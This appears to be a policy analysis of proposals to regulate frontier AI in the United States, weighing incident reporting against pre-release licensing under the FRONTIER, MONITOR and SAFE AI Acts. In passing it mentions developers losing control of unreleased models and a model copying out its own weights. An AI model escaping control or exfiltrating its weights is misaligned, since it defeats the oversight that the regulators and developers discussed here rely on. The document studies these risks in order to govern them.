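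Amodei does not favor strict approval in every field. He wants drug regulators to prepare for faster approvals, because the usual seven to eight years would hold up treatments developed with AI. On job losses, he wants measurement to be one of the first steps, because governments are unlikely to make good policy without accurate data. He argues for stricter control of AI models because their dangers are new and appear faster than regulators are used to. He adds that AI may eventually resemble nuclear material more than airplanes and need tougher rules, but he doesn't want governments to adopt those rules yet.

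Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic's policy page, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was more flexible than the essay. It said policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and evaluators improved. Anthropic was therefore still open to proceeding in stages, but it wanted the first federal stage to include more than disclosure. It later circulated its own draft bill in Congress.

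### Where the new evidence came from

The essay's main evidence is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei writes that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now of national strategic importance.

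Transparency laws could not have contributed much to this discovery. Of the three state laws Amodei mentions, only California's was in force when he wrote, and it had applied for about five months. New York's would not take effect until January 2027, and Illinois's was still awaiting the governor's signature. Amodei cites no report filed under any of them. He again refers to Anthropic's internal data as evidence that AI may soon improve itself.

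The Mythos case supports the claim that developers hold the most important evidence, since Anthropic could observe what the model did before outsiders could. But the public learned about it because Anthropic chose to publicize it. A company that expected only trouble from such an announcement might have kept quiet, which is a good reason to have a reporting duty. The case doesn't show that the existing duties would have produced the same information, or that officials would have understood it.

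Mythos is also evidence about only one of the four risks that Amodei wants the government to be able to act on. He says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after. He argued earlier that legislators should wait until the shape of a risk is clear. By that standard, Mythos would justify mandatory testing for cyberattacks but not necessarily for the other three risks. Amodei appears to have relaxed his standard as well as seen new evidence. This may be reasonable, since a demonstrated danger in one area makes similar forecasts in others more credible, but he doesn't explain how much evidence each area should need.

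### Whether reporting preserves the option to act

Amodei describes transparency laws as a way to "preserve optionality". They can do so only if governments have enough time to act between the first reliable warning and serious harm. Suppose that, under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer loses control of a model in February 2028 and reports it within 72 hours. Congress might first learn of it from the anonymized summary of January 2029. If Congress then took two years to pass a licensing law, and the agency took six months to write the rules, licensing would begin in July 2031, almost three and a half years after the incident. By Amodei's account, AI took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies.

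A public scandal could make Congress move faster, and the bill's emergency powers could stop an individual model within weeks. But for reports to lead to a general licensing law, Congress's pace matters more than the 72-hour deadline.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". By the end of that period, in April 2026, California, New York and the EU had adopted reporting rules, but Congress had not. Two months later, Amodei wrote that even the new policy efforts were at least a year behind the technology.

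He thought a strong law was still possible, because clear evidence of risk and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act. But the delay meant that no such law was in place before a model like Mythos existed. How much that matters depends on whether the next dangerous ability also appears first at a company willing to warn people about it.

The history of past technologies gives some support to waiting. Parson finds that regulation of pollution and other familiar hazards usually lagged behind innovation and then caught up, as it did with cars. He counts this as success only where the damage was neither sudden nor irreversible. Some harms from AI would not meet that condition. For example, if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, or a thief copies them, regulators cannot recall every copy by requiring a license later.

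Nuclear power complicates the argument for waiting. Collingridge considered it an extreme example of his dilemma, and experts could not calculate its risks reliably. Yet Parson judges that regulators and operators controlled those risks well by building in several layers of protection, even though they did not fully understand what could go wrong. Some of the precautions may have been excessive or ineffective. Control was easier because a few competent organizations ran the plants, and frontier training is similarly concentrated in a few companies. But AI models are much easier to copy than reactors, and Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because people define them loosely and use them in many ways.

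For risks that could cause serious harm during the wait, he recommends imposing controls early and designing them so regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. Advocates of immediate licensing make a similar argument.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let S be the money a government would save by waiting for better evidence and writing a better rule. Let H be the cost of a disaster, and q the probability that a disaster occurs during the wait that an early license would have prevented. Waiting is cheaper if

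q × H < S.

If S is $2 billion and H is $100 billion, the break-even probability is 2%. Someone who thinks early rules would be poorly targeted can favor waiting even if a disaster is fairly likely, because such rules would prevent few disasters and q would be small. Their estimate of q would be higher if they thought even a crude license would catch the worst models. If the harm is permanent and very large, even a tiny q justifies acting now. Reports could improve estimates of all three numbers, but a government won't have them when it decides whether to wait.

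Genus and Stirling point out that, besides monitoring, Collingridge wanted societies to keep alternatives available, limit their dependence on any one technology, and prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He saw high capital costs, large units and specialized infrastructure as signs that correction would be slow. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data center using five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Investors and customers would have strong reasons to resist a license that left such a facility idle, and a reporting duty would make the facility more visible without reducing their resistance.

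To keep the option of acting later, a law would have to make problems easy to correct as well as collect information. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which means not publishing its weights until that appears safe. The FRONTIER Act would serve the same purpose by authorizing officials in advance to suspend a model. Without either safeguard, a government could learn of a danger in time to prevent it but have to wait for the legislature to grant it the power to act.

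## The case for requiring approval without waiting for more reports

Some advocates want Congress to require approval now instead of waiting for several years of reports. An approval rule would make developers show that a model was safe enough before releasing it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would require officials to find that a model was dangerous before they could stop it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator tests ten new models and finds that four are safe and one is dangerous, but can't tell whether the other five are safe. If officials have to prove danger, they can stop only the dangerous model. They will also hold back the five uncertain ones if developers have to prove safety. Supporters of requiring approval accept that some of those five may be harmless, because they think releasing a dangerous model does far more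 harm than delaying a safe one.

Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who sponsors the SAFE AI Act, appealed to this principle in a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. She said developers of the most powerful AI should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before releasing it widely.

### What reports leave out

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping or attacking someone, and a shorter deadline only brings them sooner. Developers can submit training plans and test results before release, but supporters of approval object that the developer decides what to test. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

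*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval, recounts a drug disaster from 1937. The company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A duty to report test results would not have helped, since Massengill's results were good. A regulator with power over approval could have required a toxicity test, but only if it had recognized the need for one.

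The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained. No agency could recall downloadable weights in the same way, and anyone who has a copy can train away the safeguards. This is a strong argument for requiring approval before a company publishes weights, but a weaker one for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because an emergency order can still cut off access unless someone has already stolen the weights.

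In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for government standards and mandatory, independent evaluation before both internal and external use. Congress could meet those demands without requiring a license, by punishing companies that broke the standards. Advocates of approval go further because they doubt that a penalty after release can make up for a catastrophe.

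### How approval would work in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a system in which a company cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees that experiments have shown the product is safe. Its proposal follows the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded "some large threshold".

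| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place | Grants or refuses a Training Authorization |
| During training | A plan of experiments to meet each requirement for release | Monitors the run and sets the requirements, called the Certification Basis |
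| After training | The results of the experiments | Verifies them and checks them against every requirement |
| Release and afterwards | Continued safety and security measures | Issues a deployment card with the conditions for legal use, and instructions for continued safety |

Suppose one requirement is that the model must not give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer might propose comparing two groups of beginners, one using the model and the other using only a search engine. The regulator would examine the design before anyone knew the result, so the developer couldn't run several tests and submit only the one its model passed, as it might under a reporting duty with no prescribed tests.

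The proposal requires authorization before training partly because a model's weights could be stolen before release. Someone who copies them gains almost everything the developer paid for, so a license that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such a theft. The proposal also recommends estimating the model's abilities at intervals during training. If they far exceeded the developer's forecast, the regulator would learn that the run was less predictable than the developer had believed.

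*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA as a model by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count dates from 2024, before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. It also excludes the 346 people killed in two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, a design the FAA had certified. Flying is still very safe, but certification depends on knowing what to measure. Engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear, whereas no comparable standard exists for an AI model that can write software, give medical advice and operate a computer.

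The proposal acknowledges much of this in its five main challenges: writing a specific and complete list of requirements, devising reliable experiments for each requirement, companies using models without permission, the weakness of compute as a way to sort dangerous models from safe ones, and the burden on American innovation.

### Finding training runs that nobody approved

A licensing agency would still need reports, because a company that wanted to avoid the rules would not apply for a license. *Certified Safe* makes better tracking and detection of compute one of its three urgent recommendations. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protections.

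If data centers had to report their size and use, officials could compare those reports with the list of authorized runs. At the rate in the European Commission's H100 example, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days, while 10,000 chips would need almost eight months. A cluster of 100,000 chips that had been busy for a month with no authorization would therefore deserve an inquiry. Heavy use alone would not prove a violation, since the chips could be running finished models for customers. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, so the reports would need to show who was using each cluster and for what.

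### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

In late 2026 members of Congress introduced or published two bills that would put much of this into law. Neither would require a license before training, which *Certified Safe* proposes.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department but leave testing to independent verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks. He argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. He also said Congress had failed to act on social media and had let technology companies regulate themselves.

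The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies before internal or external use. Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer released it as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation.

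The SAFE AI Act is not clearly a licensing law. Developers would have to undergo testing and meet the standards, but a power to block a release is different from a requirement that every release be approved. The two could work similarly in practice if developers had to wait for the evaluators to finish before releasing a model.

In other respects the SAFE AI Act is the tougher bill. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A license for each model would not do this, since a company could pass every test and still improve its models faster than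 anyone could supervise.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Maloy was the bill's only Republican sponsor. In November, Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

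### How much evidence a rule should need

Opponents of early licensing often ask for "evidence-based" policy. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard can defeat its own purpose. They say the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are familiar and simple to measure. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks, however large, because nobody has studied them. The missing evidence would often come from rules such as registration, outside assessments and incident reporting, so a government that waits for strong evidence of harm before adopting those rules never gets it.

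Supporters of requiring approval now point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The comparison shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the case for licensing. They set out 15 goals for policies that would help governments find and study risks, largely duties to document, assess and report. A government could adopt nearly all of them without requiring approval for anything. Their argument supports licensing only with the added premise that companies will not produce good evidence unless their right to sell depends on it.

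*Certified Safe* recommends that governments consider requiring approval under any system of AI regulation, because doing so promotes transparency and compliance. Kolt and colleagues warned that a company that must report bad results has a reason to run fewer tests. If the company also needs good results before it can sell, it has to run the tests the regulator requires. It still has a reason to make those tests easy, so the regulator must be able to recognize a weak one.

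Hawley and Blumenthal combined the two aims in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would have made federal evaluation a condition of sale. The testing program's stated purpose was to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight", so the requirement would have produced evidence for a later, permanent system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill but objected in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that developers would not have to disclose anything before training or internal use. The government therefore could not be sure what they had built until they wanted to release it.

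In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. They favor encouraging evaluation before release, more disclosure, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want many of the same measures.

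Bommasani and coauthors disagree with Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell about what to do while evidence is thin. Many of Bommasani's coauthors had signed a 2024 proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which urged governments to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, restricting it has drawbacks and prevents no harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would reply that a lack of evidence for added danger may mean only that nobody has been able to look. The 2024 proposal also suggested deciding in advance which findings should lead to which policies. Belfield's path from reporting to approval lacks such a plan, and adding one would make it harder for opponents to keep raising the standard of proof.

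Whether to wait for more evidence depends largely on who can get it and how difficult it is to get. If independent researchers could settle a question in six months, waiting for them is sensible. If only the developer can run the test, and it profits while the answer is unknown, there is good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies this demand for evidence to AI itself, arguing that nobody should accept its high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

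The burden of proof on developers can also be too heavy. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is harmless in every possible use, so a regulator that required this would approve nothing. It would also lose the evidence from ordinary use, which often reveals failures that testers missed. Regulators could avoid some of this loss by first approving a model for limited groups of users, then allowing wider release after a period of monitoring.

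### Whether an agency could judge the applications

The main practical objection is that an agency without staff, tests or standards can only refuse applications or approve them unexamined. Suppose an agency has four teams, and each needs six weeks to examine a model. Together they can examine about 34 models a year. If developers submit 50, the other 16 either wait or are released unexamined, depending on whether the law lets a company proceed when a deadline passes. The FDA faced the second possibility after the 1937 disaster because Congress gave it only 60 days to reject a new drug. More teams would shorten the queue but would not help if they had no reliable test to perform.

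The United States was far from ready to require approval in November 2026. The government's testing division was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses a new name for the division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The division's approval might not reassure anyone who doubted its independence.

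More funding is one remedy. Gizmodo reported in June that CAISI could not get funding without Congress. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have provided $300 million over three years to evaluate models. At $100 million a year, that is a tenth of what *Certified Safe* projected a single training run would cost by 2027. Testing costs much less than training, but the agency would have to compete for staff with the companies that train the models.

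The MONITOR Act would use independent verifiers, so the government would need to hire fewer testers. Officials would still need enough expertise to tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding, which could reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to recruit its own evaluators, though the 18-month delay would give it time.

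*Certified Safe* asks agencies, companies and researchers to start improving their tests immediately, and policymakers to start defining when a model is ready for release. It describes these steps as necessary for effective approval "in the future", so even this detailed case for licensing does not assume that a regulator could start work immediately. Congress could pass a licensing law now and set a later starting date, which would give the agency a deadline, but the standards might not be ready by then. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

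That example concerns a reporting law, so it weakens the claim that reporting is the safe choice for an unprepared agency. Officials who cannot define an incident or interpret a test will not learn much from reports either. But while an unread report leaves the public exposed to a danger that officials might have caught, an unread application also keeps a useful model off the market. Congress could limit these delays by first requiring approval only for risks with usable tests. Cyberattacks are the best candidate, because evaluators can give a model a practice network and observe whether it breaks in.

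## The case against treating reporting as a step toward licenses

Opponents of licensing disagree about reporting. Some welcome disclosure but want the law to require nothing more, leaving auditors, courts, customers and whistleblowers to act on what companies reveal. Others object to compulsory reporting itself, saying that it burdens companies, that the government has stretched an old statute to demand it, and that the information makes it easier for the government to impose controls later.

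### Disclosure without permission

Suppose a company publishes a promise to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. An outside auditor checks whether the company ran the tests. An employee who knows that managers skipped a test can report it, and the law protects the employee from being fired for doing so. A business that suffers an attack can cite the broken promise in court as evidence of carelessness. None of this requires the company to wait for an official to approve the model.

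Only officials can respond to a confidential report, but customers, insurers and courts can also respond to a public one, which may leave less for a regulator to do.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this position. It recommends independent audits and adverse-event reporting, in which companies tell the government about harms and failures. It advises against a single new regulator for AI because at least eight federal agencies already regulate some of its uses. Auditors have a reason to go easy on companies that pay them, so the article suggests paying auditors from a shared pool and creating a board to oversee them. But Guha and colleagues also expect incident reports to reveal trends that "necessitate regulation", so they don't treat disclosure as a permanent substitute for further rules.

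The usual model for relying on disclosure is securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish their finances. Guha and colleagues explain that skeptics credit much of its success to other features of the market. Shareholders have the money and the legal right to sue over false statements, analysts translate complicated filings into simpler signals, and investors can easily sell their shares. Few of these conditions hold for the worst risks from AI. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer whose model the attacker used, so reading the developer's disclosures would not have protected it. The hospital could sue only afterwards, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owned. Disclosure works best for risks that customers bear and can compare, but supporters of licensing worry mainly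 about harm to people who are not customers.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes deciding who must disclose based on the kind of company a developer is, rather than on whether it has trained a particular model. The paper's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would already cover a company that spent $700 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year, but not a startup spending $80 million, however capable the startup's model.

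Critics distrust compute thresholds because training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 improved its answers by doing more computation after a user asked a question, which a training total doesn't count. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The total is also hard to define, since lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data or run failed experiments. If dangerous abilities triggered the rules instead, companies would have a reason not to look for them.

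Some risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could report regularly on new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests used to look for them, as well as any major decision likely to produce a large gain in capability. These reports wouldn't require anyone to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

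The proposal leaves open what companies should have to do beyond this. The paper says that some transparency seems warranted, but that the same trigger could support anything up to supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants, which need operating licenses. It also says that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. It therefore doesn't argue that disclosure should be the end point.

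Reporting could still change the form of a later license. Reports about a company's security and management would help officials decide whether the company was fit to develop advanced AI, but would be less useful for deciding whether to approve a particular model. A company license would spare developers a wait before every release, but losing it could stop all their work at once.

Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their budgets among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already see through similar arrangements in bankruptcy, labor and banking law, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. But Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to the possibility that cheaper models from smaller companies will also become dangerous. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly covers this gap by combining the two approaches. It uses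 compute to determine which models count as frontier models, and revenue and spending to determine which developers have the heaviest duties.

Ball wrote the 2025 paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In June 2026 he criticized the government for controlling releases without written rules. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the new executive order nominally created voluntary testing but really established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". As evidence, he cited the fact that the government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable and that OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. He thought nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

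A developer in that position can't prepare for the test or show a court that it passed. This is a strong objection to improvised licensing, but a law with published tests, deadlines and appeals would answer much of it. Someone who agreed with Ball could therefore conclude that Congress should pass such a law.

### Objections to compulsory reports

Biden's 2023 order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help the government direct industry during the Korean War. Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, that the order went beyond the act. The act lets the president demand information to administer it or to study whether American industry can support national defense. Its definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure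 and emergency preparedness.

Presidents have mostly used the act to obtain physical goods, such as minerals, synthetic fuel and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra considers many of the order's concerns, including discrimination, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content, too remote from defense. Mehra also argues that the reporting duties seem better suited to "informing future regulatory frameworks" than to producing or protecting anything the military needs. Supporters of reporting would readily acknowledge that purpose, but Mehra objects that Congress had not given the president the power to collect information for it.

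The argument is stronger against the order's broad aims than against the reporting duty. The passages Mehra quotes on discrimination and labeling come from the order's opening statements of purpose. The duty covered large computing clusters and models that could pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. Officials could also have relied on the act's provision for industry studies, since the military has an interest in knowing which companies can build advanced AI. Trump revoked the order before a court decided the question.

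Mehra doesn't oppose all compulsory disclosure. The paper suggests that courts would probably let the president require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order addressed specific threats and concrete defense needs. The statutory objection also wouldn't apply if Congress itself created the duty, as it would by passing the FRONTIER Act. Mehra is wary of this route too, partly because Congress might give agencies too much power and the agencies might then depend on the largest companies for expertise.

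The paper also warns that preparing detailed disclosures would require specialized staff, delay products and weaken American companies against Chinese competitors, but it gives no cost estimates. Belfield claims instead that companies can cheaply write down what they already know. This is convincing for dates and chip counts, but less so for new safety tests, which a company might have to design, run and repeat.

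In October 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, responded to a Commerce Department proposal to put the order's reporting duty into a regulation. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. This objection is a reason to choose a different threshold rather than abandon reporting. The rule would also have burdened few open-source volunteers, since only very well-funded developers could afford a training run above the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

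### How reporting and other rules can fail

People who want some oversight but not licenses still have to ask whether reporting will work. Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that each could fail to reduce the harm it is meant to address, or could reduce that harm but undermine another goal. For example, licensing AI models to prevent biological attacks might achieve little if laboratories that synthesize dangerous pathogens remained poorly regulated. Licensing might also improve safety but keep new companies out of the market.

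The US government's experience with its own AI shows that disclosure is hard even for agencies with no trade secrets to protect from competitors. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. At best, half of the agencies known to use it did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system, and added it only after academic researchers pointed out the omission. Agencies also disagreed about what counted as AI.

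Registration depends on enforcement. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. One study found that almost 55% of the trials it sampled had broken the rules, but officials had been reluctant to punish anyone. An AI register would also need criteria that keep up with the technology. Guha and colleagues expected regulators might have to lower size thresholds quickly as small models improved, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

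Licensing officials lack agreed tests for general-purpose models, and because developers update these models often, officials must also decide which changes need new approval. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI and was experimenting with approving some future updates in advance. That experience is useful, but most of those devices do one narrow job, unlike general-purpose models.

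Audits can verify what a company reports if auditors agree on what to measure. New York City required employers to audit AI hiring tools for bias, then twice delayed enforcement while people asked what the audits had to contain. Agreeing on standards can take decades. Federal researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard for describing fingerprint ridges followed in 1986.

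Any of these rules can also turn into another. If the government must review an audit before a company releases a model, the audit works as a license. A legislature could therefore create something close to a license by adding a review period to a reporting duty. A disclosure rule can have a similar effect if only a few companies can afford to comply.

### How one law can make the next one easier

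In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002), published in the Harvard Law Review in 2003, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how this can happen even when two policies are easy to tell apart. He considers someone who might support decision A but opposes decision B, and asks whether A will make other people more likely to adopt B. A sensible legislature could stop at A, but the legislators who vote on B may not want to.

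His main example is a law requiring people to register their guns. It could lead to confiscation in six ways:

- people might come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants;
- voters might ignore registration as a small change, then ignore further small changes that add up to confiscation;
- success might give supporters of gun control political momentum;
- registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to vote against confiscation;
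- the register would tell police which homes to search, making confiscation cheaper;
- an entry in the register might give police legal grounds for a search warrant.

Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible for guns. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about whether confiscation is right.

He uses an example about street cameras to show how lower costs can change a vote. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. In each of the two groups that favor cameras, 30% would vote no because of the price. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails. A proposal for cameras alone gets 14% + 42% = 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, their price no longer matters and face recognition passes with 60%, so the voters who wanted cameras without face recognition helped bring about what they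 opposed.

### Whether AI reporting fits the pattern

The cost argument applies to AI only if reports make licensing substantially cheaper or easier. A gun register identifies millions of owners whom police would otherwise struggle to find. Officials would learn much less from a register of frontier developers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. Reports on data centers would help more, by exposing unlicensed training runs.

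The hardest part of licensing is judging the models, and reports could help by showing officials which tests predict trouble. Volokh describes a similar effect in education, where a small school-choice program can teach a government how to run a large one. If the small program fails, voters may become more skeptical of the large one. A reporting system that collected thousands of pages without helping anyone spot a danger could likewise damage the case for licensing.

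Lower costs also matter only if some legislators oppose licensing for practical reasons. Suppose 30% of a legislature wants licenses now, 25% would support them if reliable tests existed, and 45% oppose them in principle. Reports that led to reliable tests could produce a 55% majority. If the other 70% all opposed licenses in principle, support would stay at 30% even with reliable tests.

The closest parallel with gun registers is the legal effect. Just as a gun register could give police grounds for a warrant, a report on a model could help the Commerce Department justify export controls without another vote in Congress.

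Evasion could create further pressure for stricter oversight. Some people would prefer no reporting rule but, once one exists, would rather see it strictly enforced than widely ignored. If companies left test results out of their reports or kept models just under the reporting threshold, those people might support inspections they would have initially rejected.

Someone who likes reporting but fears licensing has to weigh the benefit of reporting against how much it raises the chance of licensing. For example, someone who values reporting at $1 billion and expects licensing to cost $20 billion should oppose reporting if it raises the probability of licensing by more than five percentage points. Only the increase counts, so if there was already a 40% chance that Congress would require licenses without reporting, a critic can't blame reporting for that 40%.

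This reasoning can lead a majority to reject a useful law because too many people fear the next one. Volokh's remedy is a firm legal barrier to the later step. A constitutional right to own guns, for example, could make gun owners more willing to accept registration. *Slippery Slope June*, a Volokh Conspiracy post introducing a later serialization of the article, notes that the Supreme Court has since held gun confiscation unconstitutional, but only by 5 votes to 4, so the protection may not last.

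The rule against prior restraint might give AI developers some similar reassurance if courts applied it to models. A promise in a reporting law never to require licenses would be weaker, because a later Congress could repeal it. The promise would also disappoint supporters who want reports in order to find out whether licenses are necessary.

### What governments do when they know little

Supporters of reporting reply that officials can act even when they know little. Suppose officials hear that a new model can break into banking software, but don't know who has access to it or whether its safeguards work. If they have emergency powers, they may decide it is safest to withdraw the model from everyone. With test results and customer records, they might instead restrict its hacking abilities to approved security firms and let other users keep using it for everything else.

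Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard argue in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that badly matched rules are "almost assured" without good information about harms, risks and performance. They want governments to learn more before regulating. Compute thresholds are an example of the rules legislators choose when they know little. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found that models above 10²⁶ operations were especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. The number was a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

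Ball's complaint about June 2026 only partly supports the reply. The government used broad restrictions when it had no settled standards, as predicted in the reply. But even with more reports about Fable, someone would still have had to decide how safe a model had to be.

More precise controls are also easier to defend, and so easier to pass. The prospect of such controls will reassure people who fear a badly designed license, but not those who oppose any license. For both groups, much depends on what the government would do without reports. If it would otherwise leave developers alone, reporting can only make control more likely. But if it would act after the first serious scare anyway, reports could lead it to restrict less. The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 with no AI licensing law in place, which suggests that opponents should not count on the government leaving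 developers alone.

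## Whether reports contain what a licensing decision needs

Reports can lead to more precise control only if they contain the facts officials need. To decide whether to license a model, an authority would have to answer four questions:

- Who is training the model, and with what resources?
- How capable is it, particularly at dangerous tasks?
- Do its safeguards work?
- Are its weights secure against thieves, and against the model copying them out itself?

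A developer can answer the question about resources from its own plans. Answering the others requires tests, and officials also need to know how hard the testers tried, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed federal rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered all four questions. It told the Commerce Department to collect companies' training plans, their protections for training runs and weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models subject to the order.

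In September the bureau proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reporting quarterly. It would have applied to any company planning, within six months, a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and it estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours per company, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which supports Belfield's view that answering such questions takes little work.

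Each company would have sent a short notice on fixed dates, such as April 15 and July 15, listing its plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

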